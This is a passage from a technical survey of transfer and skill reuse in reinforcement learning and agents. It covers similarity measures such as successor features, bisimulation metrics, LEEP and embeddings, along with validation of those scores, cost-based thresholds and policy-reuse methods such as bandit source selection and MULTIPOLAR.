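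The weights are the same on the slippery floor, so the stored totals still give a predicted return of 8 through the atrium. The true totals there are 0.2 deliveries and 16.4 minutes, which give a return of −14.4. The robot can't tell from this calculation that its stored totals are out of date.

The features must also be able to express the new reward. If the robot had counted only deliveries and minutes, no choice of weights could represent a penalty for crossing the atrium. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) extends the guarantees to tasks whose reward is not an exact weighted sum of the features. It also shows that the rewards of earlier tasks can serve as features, so the features don't have to be designed by hand.

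#### Results

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated space of four rooms, where an agent collected objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, creating a new task each time, for a total of 250 tasks. The average return with successor features was more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, an older method that also keeps past policies. Probabilistic policy reuse got about twice the return of ordinary Q-learning. Agents that learned their own features from the first 20 tasks also did well. They reached good performance sooner than an agent with exact features, possibly because the learned features are active in more states and so provide more to learn from.

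In a second experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach 12 locations but trained on only four of them. As it practised reaching one location, its performance improved on all the others, including the eight it never trained on. This setting favoured the method because the features were the distances to all 12 locations, so the agent could describe the unseen tasks from the start.

### Distances between decision processes

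If the dynamics may have changed too, an agent needs a measure that covers both dynamics and rewards. Reinforcement-learning researchers describe an environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of its states, actions, dynamics, rewards and discount factor. A bisimulation metric measures how differently two states behave. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, define it for a state s in the source and a state s′ in the target as

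d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γW(P₁, P₂; d) }

For each action, the first term is the difference in immediate reward. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn P₁ into P₂, where d(x, y) is the distance between states x and y. The definition is circular because W depends on d, so the calculation starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle.

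In the slippery atrium example, suppose γ = 0.9 and, to keep the calculation short, the robot receives its whole return on arrival: 8 after crossing, 4 after taking the long way, and −20 if it gets stuck. Arriving after a crossing and being stuck are 28 apart. Crossing always succeeds in the source but fails 80% of the time in the target, so matching the probabilities means moving 0.8 of the probability over a distance of 28. Crossing therefore contributes 0.9 × 0.8 × 28 ≈ 20.2. The long way is the same in both hospitals and contributes nothing, so the distance between the two junctions is 20.2.

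#### What the distance guarantees

Two states' best achievable returns can never differ by more than d. Tao and colleagues also bound the loss from reusing a policy. If the policy was optimal in the source, its loss in the target is at most

2/(1 − γ) × D

where D is the largest distance between any target state and the source state whose action the agent copies there. If the policy was not optimal in the source, the bound grows by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times its loss there.

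If the source in the hospital example also contains a stuck state that the robot never reaches, every state has an exact counterpart and the bound is 20 × 20.2, or about 403. The old policy's actual loss is 16.6, because it earns −13.0 and the long way would earn 3.6.

The distance can also be large when reuse is safe. Suppose the long way, rather than the atrium, becomes slippery. The distance between being stuck and arriving by the long way is 24, so the distance between the junctions is 0.9 × 0.8 × 24 = 17.3. This is almost as large as before, but the old policy loses nothing because it never goes that way. The distance is large because the metric takes the maximum over actions, which gives full weight to actions that no sensible policy would take. An on-policy version averages over the actions the stored policy takes, so it bounds the change in that policy's return. That change is usually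 more relevant when choosing between stored policies, though it doesn't show whether a newly trained policy would do better.

Tao and colleagues tested their bound on random environments with 20 states and five actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors. The bound always exceeded the actual loss, whereas an earlier measure of distance between environments sometimes fell below the loss. In their follow-up, *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), the much smaller value 2D also exceeded the loss in every trial. A bound of 2D would be far more useful, but they have not proved that it holds generally.

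The follow-up also covers environments with different actions. It pairs each action with the closest one in the other environment and uses the worst of these matches. Related metrics can guide individual decisions. *ExTra* (2019) describes a method that finds a matching source state, then takes the target action that behaves most like the best action in that source state.

#### Cheaper approximations

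An exact calculation has to compare every source state with every target state, and solve a transport problem for each action at each repetition. It also needs the true probabilities and rewards, which an agent in a new environment doesn't have. Estimating them from samples can be very expensive. The formula from Tao and colleagues for the number of samples per state and action is

K ≥ ln(2/α) × γ²R²|S|² / (2e²(1 − γ)⁴)

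where R is the largest reward, |S| is the number of states, e is the acceptable error in the distance, and α is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, e = 1 and α = 5%, this comes to about 6 million samples for each state and action. It is a worst-case figure, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but it shows why few people compute the exact metric for a real robot.

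Grouping similar states and comparing one representative of each group reduces the computation. The error is then at most (σ₁ + σ₂)/(1 − γ), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the largest distances between a state and its representative in each environment. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, also reduces the computation because it avoids the transport problems. But total variation ignores how similar the states are, so slipping a centimetre counts as much as falling down the stairs. For the slippery atrium, it gives an upper limit on the distance of 2,016, a hundred times the exact value.

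A third approach, also from Tao and colleagues, suits cases where the source is fully known, as a simulator is, but the engineer has only recorded data from the real target. It compares only the target states with enough samples, so it may leave out rare states, which can include the dangerous ones. Alam and colleagues also use differences in dynamics and rewards to compare environments that share the same states and actions. Their measure doesn't require learning an optimal policy first.

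### Learned task embeddings

When images of the environments are available, a network can learn which features to compare. *FAST* (Capurso, Piccoli and Bacciu, 2025) applies this to simulated driving. The agent has policies for tasks such as motorway driving, merging and crossing a roundabout, and has to learn to race on a new track.

FAST represents each task with two lists of numbers. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and then reconstruct them, turns four consecutive frames into the first list, which has 128 numbers. The language model BERT turns a short description of the task into the second list. FAST joins the lists, rescales the entries to between 0 and 1, and computes the cosine similarity between the target and each source.

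The agent repeats this comparison every K steps. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the corresponding source policy drives the car for the next K steps. Otherwise, the agent's own policy does. In both cases, SAC trains the agent's own policy on the resulting data, so the final policy can run without the source policies.

Capurso and colleagues tested FAST on an oval called Indiana, a harder racetrack, and a longer custom track. These are the average rewards:

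| Track and training steps | SAC alone | FAST with frames | FAST with frames and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, 10 million | 55 | 54 | 108 |
| Racetrack, 10 million | 208 | 231 | 230 |
| Racetrack, 2 million | Not reported | 160 | 214 |
| Custom track, 10 million | 209 | 220 | 196 |
| Custom track, 2 million | Not reported | 171 | 152 |

The paper claims comparable results with a fifth of the training. On the racetrack, FAST with text reached 214 after 2 million steps, while SAC reached 208 after 10 million. But the paper gives no result for SAC after 2 million steps, so SAC may have learned just as quickly and then levelled off. On the custom track, both versions of FAST earned less reward after 2 million steps than SAC did after 10 million, although their cars travelled further.

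The large gain on Indiana is also uncertain. Rewards varied so much between episodes that, with 50 test episodes per method, the difference of 53 points has a standard error of about 30. All training used one random seed, so another run might rank the methods differently. Capurso and colleagues also chose K and the threshold for each track by grid search, which means training on the target repeatedly, and the 2 million steps don't include that search.

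The descriptions helped on Indiana but not consistently elsewhere. This is unsurprising for the custom track, which had the same description as the ordinary racetrack. The researchers also changed the reward to penalise cars that made no progress, after some had learned to drive back and forth. Neither the frames nor the descriptions would show this change.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. Once all entries lie between 0 and 1, the cosine cannot be negative, and two lists of independent random numbers spread evenly over that range would have a similarity of about 0.75, which is above the tuned thresholds of between 0.5 and 0.7. A similarity of 0.7 is therefore not evidence by itself that two tasks are alike, and an engineer would need to measure the similarity between unrelated tasks before setting a threshold.

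Other systems supplement embeddings with evidence from use. For example, MOSAIC adds performance signals to the cosine similarity (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2026, *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems*).

### Transferability scores for pretrained models

Engineers often reuse a pretrained network, such as a robot's vision system, and must choose among several. Training each one on the target would show which works best but may take too long. A transferability score uses a small set of target examples to estimate which network would do best, without any training.

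One such score is LEEP, short for log expected empirical prediction. It applies to networks that classify their inputs and uses the old labels to predict the new ones. Suppose a warehouse robot has a network that distinguishes boxes from bags, and it now has to distinguish sturdy items from fragile ones. The engineer runs the network on four labelled items:

| Item | Correct new label | Network's probability of "box" | Network's probability of "bag" | Probability LEEP gives the correct label |
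|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sturdy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | Sturdy | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | Fragile | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Fragile | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The next step is to relate the old labels to the new ones. The "box" probabilities add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from sturdy items, so P(sturdy | box) = 1.6/2.0 = 0.8. Similarly, P(sturdy | bag) = 0.4/2.0 = 0.2.

LEEP then predicts each item's new label by way of the old ones. For item 1, the probability of "sturdy" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The score is the average logarithm of the probabilities given to the correct labels:

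LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ ln( Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) × p_z(xᵢ) )

where xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its correct new label, z runs over the old labels, and p_z(xᵢ) is the network's probability for old label z. Here the score is −0.39. A perfect score is 0, and a network that gave the same output for every item would score ln 0.5 = −0.69. This network is therefore a better candidate than one whose outputs ignore the difference between sturdy and fragile items.

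The LEEP score predicts how candidate networks will rank after training on the target. It doesn't predict negative transfer, because one candidate will have the highest score even if all of them would do worse than a network trained from scratch. LEEP can also score a network too highly if the network has many old labels and there are few target examples. LEEP uses the same examples to build its table and to test it, so if each example gets an old label that almost no other example shares, that label appears to predict the example's new label perfectly.

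For an agent's policy, the engineer would need a substitute for labels, such as the actions of a skilled operator. The score would then measure each decision separately and leave out its later consequences.

Zhang and colleagues describe an alternative, the domain transferability estimate, that needs no labels from the target. It divides the spread between classes in the source by the spread between source and target, so it is high when the source classes are easy to tell apart and the target inputs resemble the source inputs. But without target labels, it would not detect the difference between the two expense offices.

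### Which criterion to use

Visús and colleagues doubt that any one measure is best for every problem, because measures capture different kinds of similarity and transfer methods differ in which kinds they rely on. An engineer choosing a measure should therefore start with what is likely to have changed between the environments and what data the target can provide.

| Criterion | Data needed | Cost | Assumptions | Typical failure |
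|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of observations | Images or sensor readings from both environments | Low once the encoder is trained | Situations that look alike call for the same actions | The scene looks the same but the rewards or dynamics differ |
| Text descriptions | One description per task | Very low | The descriptions mention what matters | The writer leaves out a decisive condition |
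| One-step model of the dynamics | States, actions and next states from both environments | Moderate | The rewards match and the records cover the important states | The agent has never visited the place that changed |
| Successor features | Stored feature totals and the target's weights | Low at the time of choice, after training on each source | The dynamics match and the features can express the new reward | The stored totals are out of date and predict a good return |
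| Bisimulation metric | Dynamics and rewards of both environments, or a great many samples | High, and grows with the product of the numbers of states | The agent can match states and actions between environments | Actions that the policy never takes make the distance large |
| Comparison of learned policies | A good policy for the target | At least partial training on the target | Sources with similar policies are useful to reuse | The answer comes too late to save training |
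| LEEP | Labelled target examples and the outputs of each source network | One pass through each network | The old labels carry information about the new ones | The best-ranked network is still worse than a new one |

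## Testing whether a similarity score can be trusted

The criteria in the previous section rank sources, but even a correct ranking doesn't show whether the best source will help. The invented figures below are the marginal effects of four sources on two targets, in percentage points. Each source has the same similarity score for both targets.

| Source | Similarity score | Effect on target X | Effect on target Y |
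|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +6 | −1 |
| B | 0.8 | +4 | −3 |
| C | 0.7 | +1 | −5 |
| D | 0.6 | −2 | −8 |

The score ranks the sources perfectly for both targets. On X, a threshold of 0.65 separates the three helpful sources from the harmful one. On Y, the same threshold lets three harmful sources through, even though the agent should reuse nothing. A trustworthy score must therefore predict the sign of the marginal effect, which is a stricter requirement than detecting whether two tasks concern the same subject.

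Similarity scores may not predict whether reusing a skill will cause harm. Many give the same value for transfer from task A to task B as from B to A, although harm may occur in only one direction. Text embeddings can miss a changed step or precondition that decides whether a procedure works. Comparing two tasks also doesn't show how well the agent performs without the reused skill.

### Scores for pretrained networks

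A large study of image models shows that one favourable test of a score proves little. In *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?*, Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) compared five transferability scores, including LEEP, as ways of choosing a pretrained network. For semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class, they trained a network on each of 17 datasets and then trained it further on each of the other 16. For image classification, they took pretrained networks of 19 designs and trained each further on nine datasets. They then varied the pool of candidate networks, the target dataset and the measure of a score's quality, which gave about 715,000 experiments. These experiments recombine the results of only 443 training runs (17 × 16 + 19 × 9).

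Each experiment ranked the five scores from best to worst. To measure how stable these rankings were, Agostinelli and colleagues compared experiments that differed only in the target dataset, using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.23 for segmentation and 0.62 for classification. Rankings changed less when only the candidate pool differed (0.60 and 0.80), but any two pools shared more than half their networks, which makes agreement more likely.

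The best score also depended on the type of task. LogME, which estimates how well a network's features account for the target labels, came first in 56% of the segmentation experiments but 17% of the classification ones. NLEEP, a variant of LEEP, came first in 4% of the segmentation experiments and 73% of the classification ones. LEEP itself came first in 9% and 1%, respectively.

In another test, counting a target task's classes worked almost as well as the best scores. The researchers kept one network fixed and created 100 target tasks from each of four datasets by sampling between 2% and 100% of the classes. They then used each score to predict on which targets the network would be most accurate. LEEP's average rank correlation, weighted towards the top of the list, was 0.876, compared with 0.866 for the class count. LogME's was −0.781, so it ranked the targets almost backwards. When every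 target had half the classes, LEEP's correlation fell to 0.424 and LogME's rose to 0.462, which suggests that most of LEEP's earlier correlation probably came from the number of classes.

These experiments compare pretrained networks, or targets, with one another. None includes a network trained from scratch for comparison, so they test whether the similarity score ranks the options correctly but not whether it predicts if transfer will help or harm.

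### Changed steps in written skills

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more specific weakness in text similarity while checking *ContinualSkillBench*, their benchmark for agents that build up skills over time. They were testing whether its later tasks needed skills that the agent had practised on earlier ones. A language model listed the core skills for each of 500 tasks in law, finance, healthcare, mathematics and office work. The researchers then compared all 240,065 pairs of skills within the same field in two ways. The first was the cosine similarity of embeddings, with a threshold of 0.85 for a match. The second used the language model Gemma-3-12B, which scored from 0 to 1 how far the two skills were the same operation, based on their names and descriptions, with a threshold of 0.90.

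The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.553, or 0.516 by rank. Only 18% of the pairs that passed either threshold passed both, which gives these counts:

| | Gemma: same operation | Gemma: different |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings: match | 172 | 77 |
| Embeddings: no match | 704 | 239,112 |

Gemma therefore rejected almost a third of the pairs that the embeddings matched. In one rejected pair, the skills were reading JSON files and reading JSONL files, which had an embedding similarity of 0.930 but a Gemma score of 0.30. A JSON file contains a single structure, while a JSONL file has a separate one on each line, so code written for JSON usually fails on JSONL. Conversely, Gemma gave 0.95 to reconciling several documents and synthesising evidence from several documents, which had an embedding similarity of only 0.589.

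Gemma's scores are judgments based on short descriptions, and the comparison didn't include running one skill in place of another. Some of the scores are debatable. For example, 0.95 seems high because reconciling documents normally means resolving contradictions between them, which a synthesis doesn't have to do. The counts also depend on where Guan and colleagues set the two thresholds. The result shows that embedding scores often differ from Gemma's judgments of function, but not how often either would predict harm.

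The disagreement hardly mattered for describing a whole collection. By Gemma's judgments, 25.7% of a task's core skills had an equivalent in the previous five tasks, compared with 20.4% when the tasks were in random order. In all five fields, embeddings also showed more recurring skills in the original order than in a random one. A score can be accurate enough for an average like this but still be a poor basis for decisions about a single skill.

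*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates skills by results rather than opinions. When several skills were relevant to the same task, ranking them by relevance often placed more useful ones below the first choice. For example, one relevant skill left the agent to identify units and do some of the data cleaning itself, and the ranking didn't fully reflect this gap. Choosing skills by whether they supported the operations the task required led to better results, though the chosen skill could still do worse than using none.

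Xu, Yang and Huang (2026), in *HYPERSKILL*, also object that semantic similarity measures only whether a skill's description looks like the task. Their agent retrieves past attempts at related tasks and ranks skills by how many of those attempts produced them. This ranking uses more evidence than the description alone, but it measures how common a skill is, not its marginal effect. If a model draws the lesson "verify the result" from nearly every attempt, that lesson will rank high whether or not it helps. The agent also finds related attempts by embedding similarity, so errors in the embeddings can still affect which skills it chooses.

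Even a score that predicts success well may depend on the embedding model it uses. *Break It Down, Pass It On* rates skills with a utility score whose rank correlation with task success was 0.98 for one agent. With a different embedding model, the correlation fell to 0.79 for that agent but stayed at 0.95 for another. These correlations were calculated across ten groups ordered by score. Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter, so the correlation for individual decisions would be lower.

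### Direction, target and ability

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a threshold on it must either allow transfer in both directions or block it in both. In the household tasks described earlier, raw records did much harm in only one direction.

A similarity score doesn't have to be the same in both directions. Guan and colleagues put their tasks in order by asking GPT-5.4, for each sampled pair, whether doing task A first would help with task B and, separately, whether doing B first would help with A. Two people then labelled 400 of these judgments without seeing the model's answers, and their agreed labels matched the model's in 356 cases (89%). This shows that a model can produce directional judgments that people find reasonable, but not that practising A improved performance on B.

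The same skill can also have different effects on different targets, which a single quality rating per skill cannot capture. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a skill called "insert" raised performance by 0.084 on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, its estimated effect was −0.035. The benefit did not carry over, but the harm is unproven because the confidence interval includes zero. *SkillEval* (2026) examined human-written skills reused word for word on several tasks, counting only tasks where no other skill was available. The gain from the same text varied substantially between tasks. Even for one of the steadier skills, it differed by 7.4 points.

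The agent's ability without help also matters. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 199 tasks in mathematics, logic, medical calculation and applying theorems. The model attempted each task with no skill, with the skill that the benchmark lists as correct, and with the other skill ranked highest by BM25, a word-matching formula.

| Skill in the context | Correct answers | Tasks where the skill only added cost |
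|---|---|---|
| None | 162 (81.4%) | – |
| Listed as correct | 166 (83.4%) | 142 |
| Highest-ranked other skill | 156 (78.4%) | 169 |

The highest-ranked skill other than the correct one turned 12 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Even the correct skill made little difference, because the model could already solve four-fifths of the tasks. A ranking based on the words in the task and the skill cannot account for what the model can already do. The test was severe because it deliberately left out the best match, but an agent whose library lacks the right skill is in a similar position.

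### When a threshold blocks useful skills

A low similarity score is not good evidence that a skill will do harm, so a strict threshold is not necessarily the safest choice. *SkillMem* (Zhu, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents, such as a planner and a critic, exchange internal model states instead of text. For each question, the system loads the skill with the highest cosine similarity, however low. When Zhu and colleagues tried a small positive threshold, a large majority of questions got no skill, and they concluded that the threshold understated the benefit of skills. They give no figures for this comparison.

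The nature of the skills may explain this. Many are general habits, such as converting rates to a common unit or restating which quantity the question asks for. These habits are useful for a physics problem, even though the skill and the problem may share almost no words. Each benchmark's library also had only 8 to 10 skills, all drawn from examples of that benchmark, so a threshold could block many suitable skills and had few unsuitable ones to block. In a public collection of thousands of skills, the balance between suitable and unsuitable skills could be very different.

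Loading a skill every time had its own costs. The table compares the system with the same agents without skills on six benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmarks with a gain | Benchmarks with a loss | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 4 | 4.8 |

When the smallest model's agents exchanged internal states, adding skills raised its accuracy on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K from 72.4% to 89.9%. The same model scored 89.4% without skills when its agents exchanged ordinary text, so the skills mostly recovered what the agents had lost by exchanging internal states. The largest model had less to recover and more often did worse with skills. Each model had its own skill library, so the models differed in more than ability. But the rule for choosing a skill was the same for every model, and whether it helped depended heavily on the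 model.

Similarity scores have worked better in reinforcement learning, where they can use dynamics and rewards instead of descriptions. Alam and colleagues report that their measure closely matched the observed benefit of transfer. Their example is an agent that has learned to reach a goal in a building with four rooms. In one target building, the goal and doorways have moved slightly, and the old policy gives poor guidance only for the last four actions. In another, they have moved further, and the policy gives poor guidance for the last thirteen. Transfer helps less in the second building, as its lower similarity suggests, but it still helps, so a threshold set between the two similarity scores would have blocked a useful policy.

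### How to validate a score

An operator can find out how far to trust a similarity score by testing it on pairs of source and target tasks where the skill's effect is known. Measuring that effect requires running the target task with and without the source task's skill. Any two tasks are worth testing in both directions. The sample must include low-scoring pairs because an agent's ordinary logs cover only skills that scored high enough for the agent to load. An operator can't use those logs to count the useful skills that a threshold blocked.

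The usual check on the ranking is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ sgn(Mᵢ − Mⱼ) × sgn(Eᵢ − Eⱼ)

M is the score, E is the measured effect, n is the number of sources, and the sum runs over every pair of sources. Each term is +1 if the source with the higher score also has the better effect and −1 if it has the worse effect. The formula gives all sources equal weight, so someone who will use only the best one may prefer relative top-1 accuracy, which divides the accuracy of the highest-scoring source by that of the best source. If these accuracies are 70% and 72%, the result is 0.97, which looks excellent even if an agent trained from scratch would reach 80%.

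For that reason, the operator also needs the sign accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the score, at a given threshold, correctly predicts help or harm. The operator should compare it with the accuracy of loading everything, which amounts to always predicting help. If 75% of the pairs are helpful, that rule is right 75% of the time. It is more informative to report separately the share of helpful pairs and the share of harmful pairs that pass the threshold.

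Measurement error limits this test because it will give many small effects the wrong sign. If 20% of the pairs have the wrong sign, even a perfect score will appear only about 80% accurate. Another check is to average the effects of all the pairs that the threshold would block. This needs far fewer runs per pair because random errors largely cancel out in the average. If the average is positive, the threshold would block more benefit than harm.

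The final test should use task families that were not used to choose the score or its threshold. For example, an operator might set the threshold on spreadsheet and web-search tasks, then test it on software repair. Splitting the pairs at random is not enough, because near-copies of the same task could end up on both sides. New task families matter because Agostinelli and colleagues found that changing the target dataset often changed which score was best. Their experiment with the number of classes also suggests comparing the score with a trivial baseline, which for an agent could be its success rate without skills. If that baseline predicts harm as well as the similarity score does, the score adds little.

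### Setting the threshold by cost

A hypothetical agent has 100 possible reuses, of which 75 would help and 25 would do harm. Huang, Xu and colleagues found the same share of harm in their 150 pairings. A threshold lets through 80% of the helpful reuses and 60% of the harmful ones.

| | Helpful | Harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Blocked | 15 | 10 | 25 |

Of the 75 reuses that pass the threshold, 15 (20%) still do harm, compared with 25% if the agent loaded everything. The threshold's sign accuracy is (60 + 10)/100 = 70%, which is worse than the 75% from always predicting help. The threshold may still be worth using, depending on how much each reuse could help or harm.

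Suppose each helpful reuse gains 4 points. Blocking 15 of them gives up 60 points. If each harmful reuse loses 2 points, blocking 10 of them saves only 20, so the threshold costs more than it saves. If each loses 10 points, it saves 100 and is worth having. These are the total effects over all 100 cases:

| Loss from each harmful reuse | Load everything | Use the threshold | Load nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
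| 2 points | +250 | +210 | 0 |
| 6 points | +150 | +150 | 0 |
| 10 points | +50 | +90 | 0 |
| 20 points | −200 | −60 | 0 |

The threshold is the best of the three policies when a harmful reuse loses between 6 and 16 points. Below 6, the agent should load everything. Above 16, it should load nothing, because the losses from the 15 harmful reuses that pass the threshold would outweigh the gains from the 60 helpful ones. The losses should include wasted tokens and time if those matter to the operator.

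The same reasoning applies to a single reuse or to a group with similar scores. If p is the probability that the skill will help and L is the loss if it does harm, loading pays on average when

4p > L(1 − p), or p > L / (4 + L)

Reuse is therefore worthwhile only if p, the probability that it helps, is above 33% when a harmful reuse loses 2 points (L = 2) and above 71% when it loses 10 (L = 10). The threshold blocks 25 reuses, of which 15, or 60%, would have helped. Blocking this group is a mistake if L is 2 and correct if L is 10.

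A hundred measured pairs, only 25 of them harmful, give an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of harmful pairs that pass the threshold runs from about 40% to 80%, so the threshold might block as few as 5 of them or as many as 15. The loss per harmful reuse above which the threshold is worth using could then be anywhere from 4 to 12 points, and an operator who expects losses of 10 can't yet be sure that it is worth using. The result also depends on how often reuse does harm in a given library. If half the reuses were harmful and the pass rates stayed the same, the threshold would be worth using above a loss of 2 points instead of 6, but 43% of the skills it let through would do harm.

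## Selecting and weighting sources while the agent trains

While training, an agent can try its stored policies on the target task, record the reward each one gets, and rely more on those that do well. It doesn't need a description of the tasks or a similarity score to predict whether reuse will help. However, it has to run harmful policies to find out that they are harmful.

### Probabilistic policy reuse

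Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gave a learning agent three options: follow the policy it is currently learning, explore with a random action, or follow an old policy. Before each episode (one attempt at the task), the agent picks either an old policy or the new one. As *Similarity metrics for Different Market Scenarios in Abides* (2021) summarises the method, the choice depends on the average return W that each policy has earned on the target so far. The usual formula for the probability of picking policy j is

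P(j) = e^(τWⱼ) / Σᵢ e^(τWᵢ)

where the sum includes the new policy. The parameter τ starts at zero, which makes all policies equally likely, and it rises during training, so the choice increasingly favours the policy with the highest return. Suppose τ rises by 0.05 per episode, and the agent has two old policies, A and B.

| Policy | W after 100 episodes | Probability (τ = 5) | W after 1,000 episodes | Probability (τ = 50) |
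|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 0.05 | 17% | 0.35 | 92% |
| A | 0.30 | 60% | 0.30 | 8% |
| B | 0.10 | 22% | 0.10 | Below 0.01% |

Early on, the agent mostly follows A, which takes it to useful parts of the environment. It learns a new policy from those episodes, and once that policy earns more reward than A, the agent mostly uses it.

The switch from old policies to the agent's own learning can go wrong in two ways. *Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (2013) objects that the agent switches after the initial phase even if one of the old policies is already optimal. The agent can also fail to switch. In a test where the target task's goal lay on the way to an old goal, the agent ended up permanently reusing the old policy in 2 of 10 runs because it earned more reward than the half-trained new one.

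### Choosing a source as a bandit problem

That test comes from *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2018), which treats the choice of source as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name refers to a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown average payouts. A gambler who keeps playing the best machine so far may miss a better one, but testing the others costs money.

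A standard solution, UCB1, gives each source the score

W + √(2 ln N / n)

where W is the source's mean return, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the total number of trials of all sources. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent tries a source more often. After trying every source once, the agent always picks the one with the highest score. Here is one round after 20 trials:

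| Source | Mean return | Trials | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.77 | 1.37 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 1.09 | 1.59 |
| C | 0.4 | 5 | 1.09 | 1.49 |

The agent tries B next, although A has the best record, because five trials are weak evidence that B is worse.

Li and Zhang's experiments use a much smaller bonus. Their simulated robot earns 1 for reaching a goal, discounted by 5% per step, so a goal 20 steps away is worth 0.36. The returns vary little, and a bonus near 1 would outweigh the differences between sources. Li and Zhang therefore replace the 2 in the formula with 0.0049. With this value, the scores in the example would be 0.64, 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent would choose A. An engineer who copies the standard formula without checking the scale of the returns may spend too many trials on poor sources or too few on promising ones.

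#### Where learning from scratch fits in

Fernández and Veloso's agent weighs the new policy against the old ones. Li and Zhang leave it out of the bandit, because the guarantee for UCB1 requires each option to have a fixed average return, and a policy in training keeps changing. In episode k, their agent instead reuses a source with probability

p = 1500 / (k + 1500)

and otherwise follows its own policy with 10% random actions. The probability of reuse is 75% in episode 500, 50% in episode 1,500 and still 27% in episode 4,000, the last one. About half of all episodes reuse a source.

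In a reuse episode, the agent follows the source with probability 0.95^h at step h, which falls to 60% at step 10 and 8% at step 50. Otherwise it acts at random, which lets it leave the path to the old goal. The agent trains its own policy on every episode using Q-learning, which can learn the value of actions that another policy chose.

With four sources, one of them relevant, the agent's average return passed 0.3 within 500 episodes and ended above 0.35. It learned faster than Fernández and Veloso's method, both here and on nine other goals that each lay in the same room as an old one. When none of the sources was relevant, it learned about as fast as Q-learning from scratch. In that case, Fernández and Veloso's method levelled off after about 1,000 episodes. Li and Zhang attribute this to its lack of further exploration, so the old policies may not have been the cause.

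Li and Zhang's learning curves leave out the reward the agent earned during training episodes, in half of which it followed an old policy or acted at random. The curves show only the tests run after each episode, when the agent used its own policy without any reuse or random actions. The reward earned during training hardly matters in a simulator, but it would matter on a real robot.

#### Later versions

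Some agents have too few episodes to learn a new policy. For this case, *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) has the agent keep a belief about which known type of task it is facing. One version samples a task type from that belief and uses the stored policy that works best for that type. This can find a good stored policy quickly, but it cannot produce a policy better than those already stored.

Glatt and Costa's *Policy Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposed extending policy reuse to deep neural networks. *Efficient Bayesian Policy Reuse with a Scalable Observation Model* (2022) later compared its own method with deep versions of Fernández and Veloso's method and Li and Zhang's. To make the comparison equal, it prevented those two methods from learning a new policy. Learning a new policy is their main protection when the library has no useful source, so the comparison shows how well they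 select among sources but not how well they avoid negative transfer.

### Combining sources within an episode

A source may be useful in only part of the target, as with the delivery robot in the yard and the warehouse. An agent that follows one source for a whole episode cannot restrict that source to the part where it helps.

In *Context-Aware Policy Reuse* (2018), the agent learns which source policy to follow in each state, ideally one that takes the same action there as the best policy for the target task. This works only if some source takes the right action. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy Transfer* that the method therefore needs extra hand-made policies, such as one that always goes left. With continuous actions, such as a steering angle, no short list of these policies can cover every possibility.

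An agent can also blend the sources' actions. A method called A2T trains a network to give each source a weight that depends on the state. Barekatain, Yonetani and Hamaya (2019), in *MULTIPOLAR*, use weights that are the same in every state but add a correction:

F(s) = (1/K) × (θ₁μ₁(s) + … + θ_K μ_K(s)) + c(s)

Here μᵢ(s) is the action of source i in state s, K is the number of sources, θᵢ is a learned weight, and c is a new network that learns the correction. Each component of an action, such as the force at one joint, has its own weight. The agent trains the weights and the correction together to raise its return on the target, and adds random variation to F(s) when it acts.

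Suppose two sources propose motor forces of 0.8 and −0.4, with weights of 1.5 and 0.1. The blend is (1.2 − 0.04)/2 = 0.58, and a correction of 0.07 makes it 0.65. The weights can take any value and need not add up to 1, so the agent can amplify a source, ignore it or reverse it, as it might if a motor were wired backwards.

Barekatain and colleagues designed this method for robots that do the same job with different bodies. They argue that a difference such as heavier limbs affects the best action in every state, so the weights need not depend on the state. That would be a poor assumption for the hospital robot, because the floor is slippery only in the atrium. The correction network would have to account for the difference between the atrium and the rest of the hospital.

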